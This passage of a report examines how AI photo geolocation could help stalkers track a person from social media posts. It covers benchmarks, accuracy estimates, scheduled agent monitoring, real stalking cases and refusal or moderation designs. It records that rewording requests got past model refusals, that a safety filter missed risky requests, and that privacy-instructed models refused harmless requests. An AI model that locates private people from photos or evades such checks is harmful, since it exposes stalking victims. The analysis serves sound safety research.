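| Argus | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Argus improved most over the simpler agent on attributes that required combining posts, scoring 0.56 against 0.39. Without its shared record of evidence, its score on these attributes fell to 0.38. This supports the idea that keeping track of weak clues matters more than finding additional ones.

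The exact numbers may be unreliable. The 0.56 applies to a group containing 50.7% of the leaked attributes, but the paper elsewhere gives the cross-post share as 63.4% and doesn't explain the difference. Argus's overall score of 0.55 is also lower than its score in each of the four groups that make up the total, which is impossible for a weighted average. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or they were calculated in different ways.

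The score is also weak evidence about location in particular, because the paper gives no separate result for home addresses. The closest result is for a group that combines addresses with occupation, income, education and possessions, where Argus scored 0.56 and the simpler agent 0.43. An agent could get a similar score by being good at guessing income rather than addresses.

The scoring barely penalizes false accusations. It covers only attributes that the posts really leak, so an agent that wrongly concludes Marta has a criminal record loses no marks if her posts leak nothing about her legal status. A wrong address scores zero, the same as no address, although it makes a considerable difference to the person who lives there.

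The test's largest limitation is that the clues were planted. An AI model planned which attributes each account would leak and spread the clues over its ten posts, and people then edited the images to make the clues visible. Real accounts contain long stretches of posts, such as photos of lunches and sunsets, that reveal nothing. The test can show that agents can combine scattered clues, but not how often ordinary accounts contain enough of them.

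The images are also artificial. Some contain the names of real places so that an agent can look them up, but the rooftops in a generated street need not match any real town. SopriBench therefore tests reading and connecting clues much more than photo geolocation. Peng and colleagues report that 104 people found it hard to tell the generated pictures from real ones, scoring 0.44, but a correct "probably" earned only half marks. If every correct answer counts fully, people were right 61% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

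*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, a 2025 study, tested a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 251 volunteers, who each supplied ten photos and described themselves truthfully. The system tried to infer 12 attributes of each person. It scored 96 out of 100 for the region where the person lived and 88 for daily routine. On age, sex and region together, it averaged 95, compared with 86 for human participants. It took under three and a half minutes per person, while the human participants took more than eleven.

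A region is much less precise than an address. The study also focused on private photo albums that a phone app might access, rather than posts. Volunteers chose pictures that hinted at the attributes in question, and some substituted similar public images to protect their privacy. For region, Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave the answers and graded how close they were.

Peng and colleagues ran a version of this method on SopriBench, where it scored 0.38 overall and 0.31 on clues spread across posts. The two scales aren't comparable, but the low scores suggest that success with ten chosen photos doesn't transfer easily to a whole account. Peng and colleagues also cite *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper by Du, Li and colleagues, among the works showing that AI models can expose private information in harmless-looking material. They consider most such methods closer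 to classifying or summarising a person in one go than to following clues from post to post.

The Holmes study also tested how many photos a model needs. With a carefully tuned prompt instead of the full system, and five photos per person, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 62 out of 100 across all 12 attributes. Ten photos raised this to 80, and an eleventh added less than half a point. Marta's posts after the first ten can still matter, because the volunteers had picked revealing pictures, while many of hers are of croissants.

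## What changes when each new post is located as it appears?

An observer who searches Marta's old posts learns about her life only up to the day of the search. If she moves in June, the results of a March search will still show her old flat. Someone who keeps reading her posts will probably notice the move, because a different kitchen will appear in her pictures.

A one-off search also misses whatever Marta has already removed. Suppose she posts a photo at noon, realises it shows her street sign, and deletes it at six. An observer who looks once a day, at a random time, has a one in four chance of seeing it, and one who looks every hour will see it. After she deletes the post, the observer still has their copy and whatever they concluded from it. Stories disappear after 24 hours, so a single search finds a day's worth at most, while someone who looks every day sees nearly all of them.

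Changes of routine take longer to detect. If Marta posts from the swimming pool about four times a month, at random, a month with no pool photos would happen by chance only about 2% of the time (e^−4 ≈ 0.018). The observer could then reasonably suspect that she had stopped going, though she might only have tired of photographing the pool. If she posts from there about once a month, an empty month would happen by chance 37% of the time and would be very weak evidence that she had stopped.

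Earlier posts should make each new one easier to locate. Picking the right square kilometre from all the land on Earth takes about 27 bits of information. If the observer already knows 20 places where the person posting spends most of their time, picking one of those takes a little over four bits, and a curtain recognised from an earlier post may be enough to identify it. This is an inference, and it doesn't hold when the person goes somewhere new.

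### A year of posts in numbers

Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5 on DoxBench, having it judge each photo separately, and it located 17.4% of them to within 564 metres. If Marta posts 20 photos a month, or 240 a year, someone watching her account for a year could, as a rough estimate, locate about 42 of them that closely (240 × 0.174).

GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78.4% of the photos, which would be about 188 of Marta's. Only about 22% of those answers (42 of 188) would be that precise. Half of the 188 answers would be off by more than 4.35 km, the median error.

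| What the model returns | Photos in a year |
|---|---|
| An address within 564 m | 42 |
| An address between 564 m and 4.35 km away | 52 |
| An address more than 4.35 km away | 94 |
| No usable address | 52 |

The observer would have 188 addresses but could not tell from the answers alone which 42 to trust. Asking for three addresses per photo would raise the number of photos with at least one precise answer to about 53, but the observer would then have up to about 530 addresses to sort through.

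The estimate assumes that Marta's photos are like those in DoxBench, which probably overstates the model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues deliberately included features such as house numbers and number plates when they staged their Californian scenes, while Marta posts a lot of food. Two other assumptions lower the estimate. It leaves out any help the model could get from earlier posts, and it uses a model from 2025. The best model in Anthropic's September 2026 test placed 23.7% of Flickr photos within 1 km, which would be 57 out of 240, though that test used different photos and a larger radius.

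Twenty photos a month is also a guess. *Analyzing User Activities, Demographics, Social Network Structure and User-Generated Content on Instagram* (2014) found that a typical user posted a picture every 6.5 days. At that rate, a person would post about 56 pictures a year, and the 42 precise fixes would drop to about 10. Instagram had no stories then and allowed only one picture per post, so active users probably share more today.

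Even 42 fixes a year is only about one every nine days. That is too few to follow Marta around a city, but it may be enough to keep an existing record of her regular places up to date.

### Live posts, late posts and unusual days

If someone posts a photo as soon as they take it and the model's location estimate is off by half a kilometre, they are within half a kilometre of that estimate when the post appears. If they post it two hours later and have been walking at 5 km/h, they could be anywhere within 10.5 km of the estimate, an area of about 350 km². Most of that uncertainty comes from the delay, so it hardly matters whether the model was off by half a kilometre or by two.

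Even a rough location for a live post can be useful to someone nearby. In PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo*, ChatGPT placed a night-time picture of a courtyard sculpture within 12 minutes' walk of the right spot. An estimate that close wouldn't identify anyone's home, but someone who knew Marta was there at that moment could go and look for her.

A demonstration at Medialab-Prado, a cultural centre in Madrid, showed how much prompt posting can reveal. Its creators looked at pictures that visitors to the Puerta del Sol, a central square, had posted on Instagram, and found those visitors in footage from a public webcam. They could do this because people usually posted straight after taking the picture. They expected it to be much harder, though not impossible, if people waited a good while to post.

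If Marta uploads her holiday pictures after getting back, they show where she went, but nobody can find her there any more. Waiting to post does much less to hide her home. A photo of the view from her window reveals where she lives just as well if she posts it in November instead of August, unless she has moved.

How long people usually wait is harder to establish. *State of the Geotags* (Tasse, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that people add geotags soon after being at a place. Marta's habits may differ, because those people chose to share their location and she has chosen not to. Some platforms also encourage quick posting. In simulated situations with 195 people, *Let me quickly share it* (2024) found that time pressure can affect what people decide to share, even when they don't consciously consider it.

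The time stored with a photo doesn't always show when it was taken. In a sample of 10 million public Flickr photos, *Who's Time Is It Anyway?* found that the camera's clock and the GPS time differed by more than an hour for 37%. The problem is probably smaller with phones, which usually set their clocks automatically, but an observer who sees only the time of posting knows even less about when the photo was taken.

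Posts also tend to come from unusual days. Tasse and colleagues found that people tend to geotag in uncommon places, largely to show others where they have been. Of the 78 frequent Twitter users in one of their surveys, 17 described geotagging at an event and 9 while travelling. The survey is weak evidence on its own because so few of the 4,119 people invited took part, but earlier research on check-in apps had suggested the same pattern.

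The users in the study by Drakonakis and colleagues tweeted mostly from ordinary places such as home, but Twitter's apps had automatically attached coordinates to many of those tweets, and posting a photo is usually more deliberate than tweeting a passing remark. Marta's account therefore probably overrepresents concerts and weekends away relative to her ordinary days. Three restaurant pictures in one week may reflect a birthday rather than a new habit, and a week without posts may not mean anything.

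### Compared with a GPS tracker or phone spyware

Cao and colleagues contrast social media posts, which leave a sparse, irregular trail, with ordinary movement data, in which a device records positions often and at regular intervals. A tracker that reported once a minute would record over 500,000 positions in a year, including on all the days when Marta posted nothing. The table compares the example above with what such devices can generally do, though products vary.

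| | Posts that a model locates | GPS tracker | Phone spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise fixes in a year | About 42 in the example | Hundreds of thousands, at one a minute | Similar, while the phone is on |
| Usual accuracy | Kilometres, sometimes a street | Metres, outdoors | Metres, outdoors |
| Delay | Minutes to months | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| What it follows | Whatever Marta posts | The car or bag it is in | The phone, often including messages |
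| What the observer needs | A view of her posts | A chance to hide the device | Access to the phone, or a trick to get the software onto it |
| What Marta could find | Nothing on her devices | The tracker | The software or traces of it |

As a way of following someone's movements, photo geolocation is far worse. The last two rows show its advantage for the observer, who never has to go near Marta or her phone and could start from another country, years after last seeing her. If she suspects someone is following her, she can search her car and have her phone checked, but finding nothing may wrongly convince her that she imagined it.

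Marta has more control over this source of information than over a hidden device. If she stops posting, there are no new locations to find unless friends keep posting pictures of her. A tracker in her car keeps reporting the car's location even if she stops posting.

### When the location is wrong

In the example, about 146 of the 188 answers would be off by more than 564 metres. Suppose Marta had taken all 240 photos at home and the observer believed every answer. At DoxBench's error rates, about 94 photos would be placed more than 4.35 km from her home, which would look like nearly two outings a week. The observer could catch many of these errors by comparing the photos with earlier posts that show the same rooms, but couldn't check a photo of a new place this way.

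DoxBench measures how far off the answers are, but how people might act on them is a matter of judgement. If an answer wrongly placed Marta away from home, a jealous former partner could take it as proof that she had lied about where she was or was seeing someone, and he might threaten her over an evening she had spent at home. If it placed her in another town, he could also conclude that she had moved and question her relatives there.

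The danger to other people comes partly from asking for an address, as Luo and colleagues did, because a model can give a street and number even when it has only narrowed the photo down to a district. The address may be wrong even when the answer counts as precise, and somebody who has never heard of Marta may live there.

Following posts live probably makes such mistakes more likely to cause harm. Someone going through old posts can spend weeks checking an address, but anyone hoping to catch Marta before she leaves a café has to act within the hour, on a single photo.

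### What automation adds

Checking an account by hand for ten minutes a day takes about 60 hours a year, and many people would lose interest. Automation removes most of that effort and makes it easier to follow several people at once. It doesn't make a model better at locating any particular photo.

The big AI companies now offer tasks that run repeatedly without the user present. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks, which check for changes, can use information from previous runs, and notify the user about relevant updates. As of late November 2026, free users can run a task once a day, and those on eligible paid plans once an hour. The limit on active tasks ranges from 3 to 15, depending on the plan. Some tasks can start in response to an event, but only in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, so a new post on a social network can't trigger one directly.

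According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, paying users can have Claude run tasks, including web research, as often as every hour, even while their computer is asleep. Gemini Spark allows up to 50 active schedules, including monitors for topics such as news, sport and local events, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. Google considers these monitors "not ideal" for fast-moving information. Spark isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Nigeria or the UK. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, but mainly to protect the user.

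The companies document repeated checks, memory and alerts, and give examples such as parcels, morning briefings and industry news. None of their help pages describes following a private person's account or locating new photos from it. Luo and colleagues measured how well models locate single photos. It is an inference that someone could combine these features with photo geolocation to follow a person, and how well that would work depends on whether the model complies with the request and can access the posts.

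If it did work, a record of earlier clues might matter more than speed, since the agent that Peng and colleagues built needed one to connect one post with another. An hourly check would find a new post half an hour after it appeared, on average, and a daily check after 12 hours. The delay could determine whether an observer reaches the café before the person leaves, but it makes almost no difference to finding their home.

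### Do log-in walls and scraping rules stop it?

Platforms restrict automated reading in several ways. *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records Meta's description of its defences. Visitors who aren't logged in to Facebook or Instagram can see a limited amount of public content before a log-in screen appears. Meta also limits how often anyone can request data, uses tests to tell people from machines, and runs software that looks for automated activity.

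Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells web data, collected public information from Meta's sites. The judge ruled in its favour because Meta's terms at the time prohibited automated collection only by people who were logged in, Courthouse News reported. Meta's terms now forbid automated collection without permission whether or not the collector is logged in, according to Facebook's *Automated Data Collection*, a page updated in February 2025.

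A log-in wall does less to stop an AI agent that works through the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a dispute over one such agent, which the AI company Perplexity built and its customers used to shop on Amazon. In August 2026, a US appeals court found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws. The court was reviewing a preliminary order and left open other claims, such as breach of Amazon's terms.

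Websites can't always tell such an agent from its user. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports that Meta expected browsing by its shopping agent, Muse, to appear as the user's own activity. It also notes that robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want, can't enforce that list. Amazon still showed Muse's users a page refusing access, so a site can sometimes recognise and block an agent. Both disputes concern shopping, and social networks may be stricter or better at detection.

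According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, in October 2026 Instagram's security system detected a tool from Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate. The system took this for a bot and suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a US protest group, for about 90 minutes during a national campaign. Meta apologised for the error but did not say who was running the tool or why.

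The coalition rejected the explanation, pointing out that it had posted only a handful of times that day, although Meta's revised account was about reading, not posting. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes Meta's spokesman as saying the rate of reading had "sharply increased" that day. This suggests that the tool had been reading Instagram before then without causing a suspension.

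Meta's defences seem to work best against bulk collection, which requires viewing far more posts than following one person who posts 20 photos a month. They probably give Marta some protection from companies that copy millions of profiles, but they do almost nothing to stop a former partner who opens her public profile himself every morning.

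## Who has used photos to track people, and who is most at risk?

In 2019, before chatbots could read images, a man in Tokyo tracked down a singer through her selfies. His case is the best documented of its kind because he described his method to the police and a court convicted him. Good reporting shows that people have since asked AI to help them do the same. But few cases are documented, and no court case found from 2025 or 2026 establishes that anyone located a victim by giving photos to a chatbot or a geolocation tool.

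### The Matsuoka case

Hibiki Sato, a fan of Ena Matsuoka, a singer in a Japanese pop group, enlarged photos she had posted until he could make out the scenery reflected in her eyes, then compared it with Google Street View to identify the railway station nearest her home. Ryall reports in *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol Ena Matsuoka* that Sato followed her from the station after a concert on 1 September 2019 and assaulted her as she entered her apartment building. He didn't contest the facts, and the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

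Accounts differ on how he got from the station to her door. In RNZ's *Selfie warning* (2019), he waits at the station until he sees her, then follows her home. The Associated Press (2019) cites Japanese media reports that he also studied her other pictures, including some of her apartment. An official confirmed that the reports about reflections referred to this case, but the police declined to discuss the details. Both versions could be true, since he had stalked her for some time before the attack.

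If Sato did follow her home, the photos only had to reveal her station, because he could wait there and follow her to the building. A guess half a mile from Marta's flat would not count as precise in the Californian test by Luo and colleagues, but it could still be enough for someone willing to stand outside her station every evening.

The AI models of 2025 might not have helped Sato much, because in the same test they rarely located photos of reflections precisely. A patient person could get more from such a photo than most models could.

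Cloudwards' *Viral ChatGPT Photo Geolocation Game Raises Privacy and Safety Concerns* describes another attack in Tokyo, the killing of a Japanese influencer in March 2025 while she was livestreaming. The suspect, to whom she owed money, had recognised her surroundings. The article gives the killing as an example of what AI might make easier, and doesn't suggest that he used AI.

### GeoSpy

Graylark Technologies, a company in Boston, launched GeoSpy in 2024. The tool used details such as vegetation, building style and road surface to estimate where a user's uploaded photo was taken. heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* says it could name a city or district but not a street. But SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?* reports that Graylark advertised accuracy to within a few feet. It also describes a December 2024 video in which a related product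 identified a parked truck's make and year and the addresses of nearby houses.

Graylark meant GeoSpy for public authorities, but for months anyone could use it. In January 2025, 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some users had asked for help stalking specific women. ZME Science's *This AI probably knows where your photos were taken* quotes an exchange from the company's online chat group. When asked why he wanted to find a woman's house, a user said he had an interview for a job as a private investigator and might soon "get paid to stalk people". Graylark's founder, Daniel Heinen, told him this wasn't welcome on the server.

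Heinen pushed back against such requests, and after 404 Media contacted him, Graylark closed public access to the tool. Its website then offered the tool only to police, government bodies and businesses. The requests are good evidence that some people wanted to use photo geolocation for stalking, but they don't show that the tool found anyone.

In October 2024, an official in the Los Angeles police's robbery and homicide division asked for a single GeoSpy licence, according to an email quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (August 2025). 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (February 2026) reported the first confirmed police purchases, by the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida.

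Miami-Dade paid more than $85,000, partly for a model made for the county, according to ilsoftware.it's *GeoSpy*. Graylark claims the model can be accurate to within a metre, but no one has independently confirmed this. The sheriff's cybercrime bureau analyses photos for other units and treats the results as leads. In its internal documents, the bureau warns of false positives and tells investigators to check every result against other sources.

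Graylark's own success story is weaker evidence. GeoSpy's *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025) reports that a wanted man posted a picture of a car on Instagram, the tool returned the exact address within seconds, and police arrested him 20 minutes later. The article is advertising and doesn't name the police force. It stresses that the estate was too new for Street View, but it also shows the photo beside a matching picture from GeoSpy's database. The company apparently had its own images of the place, so the tool may have relied more on matching images than on reasoning about the location.

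### From streets to rooms

GeoSpy, now called Raven, lets police identify a particular home from a photo taken inside it, Cox reported in October in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (2026). In one demonstration, Heinen searched a region using a picture of a washing machine and dryer. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), Raven compares distinctive details with pictures of the same property in online listings, even if those pictures differ from the photo.

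Raven's results included quotes from listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo, and another video suggested that Raven also used the property site Zillow. Airbnb said it was reviewing the matter, and Zillow said its terms forbid automated copying. Raven seems able to identify only homes for which it has listing photos.

This matters for a photo of Marta's kitchen, which contains few clues for a model if no window is visible. If an estate agent advertised the flat before she moved in, pictures of the same tiles and cupboards may still be online, next to the address. Graylark doesn't sell Raven to private individuals, so the observer in this example can't use it, but another company could build something similar.

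Restricting a tool to the police doesn't prevent all stalking, because officers can misuse it. AI Incident Database's *Stalkers* lists several cases involving cameras that automatically read licence plates. A police lieutenant in Kansas used such a system to review a month of his estranged wife's movements and later pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime. In August 2026, a Florida officer was accused of running 717 searches to track his estranged wife's car.

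Other services stayed open after GeoSpy closed to the public. The newsletter post *AI Can Find Where You Live From a Single Photo* describes a test in early 2026 in which one of them, Picarta, located an ordinary house in San Francisco. Picarta claims a 70% chance of predicting the location of any outdoor photo, but that figure means little without an error distance. General chatbots can also locate photos.

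### AI in recent stalking cases

AI does appear in recent stalking cases, mostly as a confidant or a way of harassing the victim.

| Type of evidence | Case | What the AI reportedly did | Photo geolocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea, March 2026 | A Pittsburgh man stalked 11 women | Encouraged him, according to prosecutors | None reported |
| Guilty plea, August 2026 | A Florida man stalked and threatened his former girlfriend | Received his messages about killing her | None reported |
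| Arrest, 2024 | A Massachusetts man allegedly harassed a professor for seven years | Posed as her and gave out her address | None reported |
| Lawsuit, 2026 | A San Francisco woman is suing OpenAI over her former partner's behaviour | Reinforced his delusions, she alleges | None reported |
| Investigative reporting, 2025 | GeoSpy users asked for help finding women | Estimated where photos came from | Requested, with no confirmed result |

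In the Pittsburgh case, Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* reports that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the man to visit more gyms to meet women, which is advice about where to find women in general. In the Massachusetts case, 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes a chatbot that could give strangers the victim's address, so whoever set it up must already have known the address.

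In the lawsuit, the woman alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports attacking her mental health, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. The case could easily be miscounted as location tracking because the headline of IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* suggests that the chatbot located her, which the article does not describe.

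The lack of cases may be partly because investigators seldom learn how a stalker found an address. In the Florida case, the police had the man's ChatGPT messages because OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, but a deputy said the material didn't include the chatbot's replies, according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. Someone who runs a model on his own computer leaves no such record with a company.

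Stalkers also have easier methods. *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met* (Komando, 2026) describes the arrests of two men in the US that August, each accused by police of stalking a woman he had seen on social media but never met. Police said one of them had researched the woman's address. Komando points out that people-search websites sell home addresses for as little as 95 cents. A company that removes people's data from such sites sponsors the article, and Komando gives no evidence that either man used one. Still, anyone who knows a woman's full name and can buy her address has little reason to study her photos. Photo geolocation is probably more useful where such sites don't exist or when the listed address is out of date.

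### People who have left an abusive partner

A former partner starts with much more information than the stranger who had to choose between 1,000 districts. If he thinks Marta is equally likely to have moved to any of five towns where she has friends, each town starts with a probability of 20%. A post that fits the right town ten times better than each of the others raises that town's probability to 71%, and a second, independent post that fits it equally well raises it to 96%.

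A man tracking his former partner may not need an AI model, because he can recognise her dog, her furniture or her sister's garden, and may know which gym she would look for in a new town. The man in the Florida case discussed the places his former girlfriend went and described waiting for her in the car park of her gym. Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that he also demanded to know why a man had commented on her TikTok video. After she blocked his phone number and Instagram account, he kept messaging her from other numbers.

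A victim can also be exposed through other people's accounts. For *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, Harrison Dupré interviewed a woman whose former fiancé had become fixated on her during long conversations with ChatGPT. After he moved to another state, he followed her family, friends and neighbours on TikTok, along with teenagers from her children's school. Even if a victim closed their own accounts, a friend's birthday pictures could still show which town they were in.

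These cases can't show how often former partners monitor social media, because they came to light only after threats, violence or public harassment. Someone who quietly watches an account may never appear in any record. The Associated Press noted in 2019 that abusive partners had for years tracked their victims by hacking and by secretly activating microphones and cameras, but that it was unclear how commonly they used high-resolution photos.

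### Other people at risk

Public figures face more potential stalkers, most of whom know them only through what they publish. Public figures also tend to post many sharp pictures and announce where they will be. Sato knew when Matsuoka had a concert, so he could work out roughly when she would get home.

Governments may also track activists and migrants, and can combine photos with official records. In August 2025, 404 Media reported on a video from GeoSpy's founder showing how the tool could help find undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. The video was a demonstration and isn't evidence that any agency used the tool this way. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that running one photo from a serious criminal case is very different from building a location database of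 people suspected of nothing. He also fears that police could arrest bystanders because of a wrong location, according to heise.

After Stanford students built PIGEON in 2023, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in KQED's *Stanford students develop AI that can pinpoint your photo locations* that governments might check people's photos to see whether they had visited a country on a watchlist. This would only require identifying the country, which the best models could already do for most street scenes in early 2025.

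Adults' posts can expose children. The former fiancé in Harrison Dupré's account published the names and ages of the woman's teenage children. A photo that identifies a child's school is particularly revealing because it shows where the child will be during fixed hours on most weekdays, and the child can't easily change the place or the hours. None of the cases found for this report involves someone using photo geolocation to find a child.

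The evidence about travellers also consists of warnings. Popular Science suggests that scammers could use a photo's location to impersonate someone in connection with a hotel booking, but gives no example. Such a scam would need little precision, and free models named the right city for most of the travel photos in McAfee's test. Even if one message in ten named the wrong city, its recipient would probably ignore it, and the other nine may still look convincing.

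### Privacy International's list of harms

The broadest survey of these risks so far is *Nowhere to Hide?*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in February 2026. It came out of a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers at the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. It reports their own tests of VLMs and reviews possible harms.

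The group overstates what VLMs can do when it concludes that they can locate "any given photo" with striking speed and accuracy, even without GPS data. In Bellingcat's test eight months later, even the leading models missed many photos by more than 25 km.

Some of the harms it lists affect the person in the photo directly, such as identification, covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and threats aimed at women. Others affect society more widely, including discriminatory policing, surveillance by authoritarian governments and a chilling effect on speech and protest. Platforms might also make money from locations they infer. Other harms involve the models' training data. For example, a model may have memorised private pictures, or someone may be able to work out whether a particular photo was used to train it.

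The list shows what could go wrong but doesn't rank the harms by how often they happen. The observers also differ widely. A platform that infers locations for advertising may already hold millions of photos and their upload times, while a former partner may have twenty photos and a good idea of where to look. Better protection of training data would not help Marta if her former partner can upload her latest post to a chatbot.

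### Legitimate uses

Journalists and fact-checkers locate photos to check whether their captions are accurate. ZME Science reports that Faktisk Verifiserbar, a Norwegian group that checks material from conflict areas, has used GeoSpy to match features in photos with countries and cities. The article also suggests using such tools to detect fraud, such as property adverts with pictures from another city.

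Heinen promotes Raven for trafficking investigations because traffickers can use short-term rentals, and a match could give police an address to check when all they have is a picture of a room. In a statement quoted by PetaPixel, OpenAI named emergency response as a use for its models' visual reasoning. Even a rough location would help someone lost in the hills who can send a photo but not coordinates. Both uses are plausible, but Heinen is selling a product, OpenAI was answering questions about privacy, and neither has given a case that outsiders could check.

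Stalking is often easier to distinguish from photo verification than from a search for a missing person. A fact-checker usually starts with a claimed location and a public event, checks whether the two match, and seldom has reason to find out where the photographer lives. In a missing-person search, as in stalking, someone supplies recent photos of a person and asks where she is. Marta's former partner could say, perhaps truthfully, that she had disappeared and he was worried about her. The police can ask her whether she wants him to know where she is, but a chatbot has only his account and her photos.

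## Should an AI model refuse to say where a photo was taken?

A tourist who likes the square in Marta's latest post might ask a chatbot where it is. A journalist might ask the same about a picture a stranger sent to the newsroom, and Marta's former partner might ask about the view from her new window. All three can upload a photo and type the same question. Marta may have the most to lose from the answer, but she isn't part of the conversation and will probably never hear about it.

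Refusing protects her from the former partner but fails the other two. How to balance their interests depends partly on how many people ask for each reason, but no company seems to have published those figures.

### How often models gave an address

In the DoxBench test by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13% of the photos and GPT-5 for 78%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave one for 23% when it answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first.

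The rate can change greatly from one model to the next. The test included the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released less than five months later, gave an address for 83% of the photos.

These figures can't be read directly as refusal rates because Luo and colleagues counted only addresses in a set format that they could check. A missing answer could be a refusal, an admission that the model didn't know, or a badly formatted reply. But models often gave an address for the same photos when the researchers reworded the request, so rewording can get around a refusal.

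The figures are also old. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models were among the best in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, so they can hardly have refused most of its requests. Claude Sonnet 4's low rates probably don't describe Anthropic's current models, although Bellingcat's test used different photos.

### What OpenAI says it does

When using o3 to locate photos became popular in April 2025, OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. In the same statement, reprinted by PetaPixel, OpenAI said it had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images and that it watched for abuse and acted on it. Heise online noted that OpenAI's announcement of the models' new image skills had not explicitly mentioned locating photos.

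Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, pointed out a gap in this. She gave o3 a picture of sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly guessed where her family was on holiday. Most people wouldn't call anything in the picture private or sensitive. A safeguard against identifying people wouldn't stop Marta's former partner either, because he already knows who she is and only needs her location.

The training doesn't seem to have made o3 withhold the locations of homes. The model gave an address for 81% of the DoxBench photos. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 327 photos of homes or their immediate surroundings in that collection. Even if o3 gave an address for all the remaining photos, it must have given one for at least 70% of these 327, though many of those addresses were wrong.

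OpenAI also promotes the ability. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a demonstration in St. Louis, a month after the statement, in which o3 traced a street-level image to a particular district in Bulgaria.

OpenAI's usage policy now forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. This fits someone who follows Marta from post to post much better than a single question about a beach, though he might still argue that she made the photos public herself. The policy also governs what users do, so it protects her only if the model declines or the company notices the misuse.

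OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, calls o3 a "refusal-trained baseline". OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions", a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe. In principle, this suits location questions, because a model can name the country and leave out the street. OpenAI reports that the method improved safety, especially for requests that could serve good or bad purposes. In DoxBench, however, GPT-5 gave an address almost as often as o3.

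### Refusing everyone, or limiting precision

Refusing every request to locate a photo is the simplest design, but a model can also reveal a location while answering other questions. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people talked to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, it sometimes gave location details nobody had asked for. To never reveal a location, a model would also have to be careful when translating a menu or explaining a street sign.

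A separate filter could check each request, but general-purpose filters seem to miss this risk. Luo and colleagues tried Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that screens for unsafe content, and it consistently labelled their requests safe. When they instructed the models to protect privacy, the models refused harmless requests but still answered risky ones. Sanda, Shinde and colleagues report in *GeoSAFE* that some models label more than 40% of risky geographic material as safe.

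Another option is to limit how precise the answer can be. To test this, Mendes and colleagues built GPTGeoChat, the photo collection that Grainge and colleagues later used. Each of its 1,000 photos comes with a conversation in which someone tries to find out from GPT-4V where the photo was taken. After each of GPT-4V's 4,072 replies, annotators recorded whether it had revealed the country, the city, the neighbourhood, the name of the exact place or the coordinates. Two people labelled 100 of the conversations, and their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

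A second model acts as the moderator and blocks any reply that reveals new information beyond a set limit. In one conversation, GPT-4V first placed a food truck in the United States, then used the area code on its menu to place it in New Orleans. If the limit is the country, the moderator should allow the first reply and block the second.

The researchers graded the moderators with a standard measure, the F1 score:

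F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked replies that the moderator was right to block, and recall is the share of replies it should have blocked that it did. The best moderators scored about 0.8 when protecting the country, city or neighbourhood. For the names of exact places, models trained on such conversations did 10% to 15% better than GPT-4V given only instructions.

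If precision and recall are both 0.8, the moderator misses one revealing reply in five. In a conversation with three such replies, at least one would get through about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49) if the misses are independent. Blocking more replies would reduce leaks but would also withhold locations that the limit allows. Mendes and colleagues found that moderators without special training tended to make mostly one of these errors, while trained ones were better balanced.

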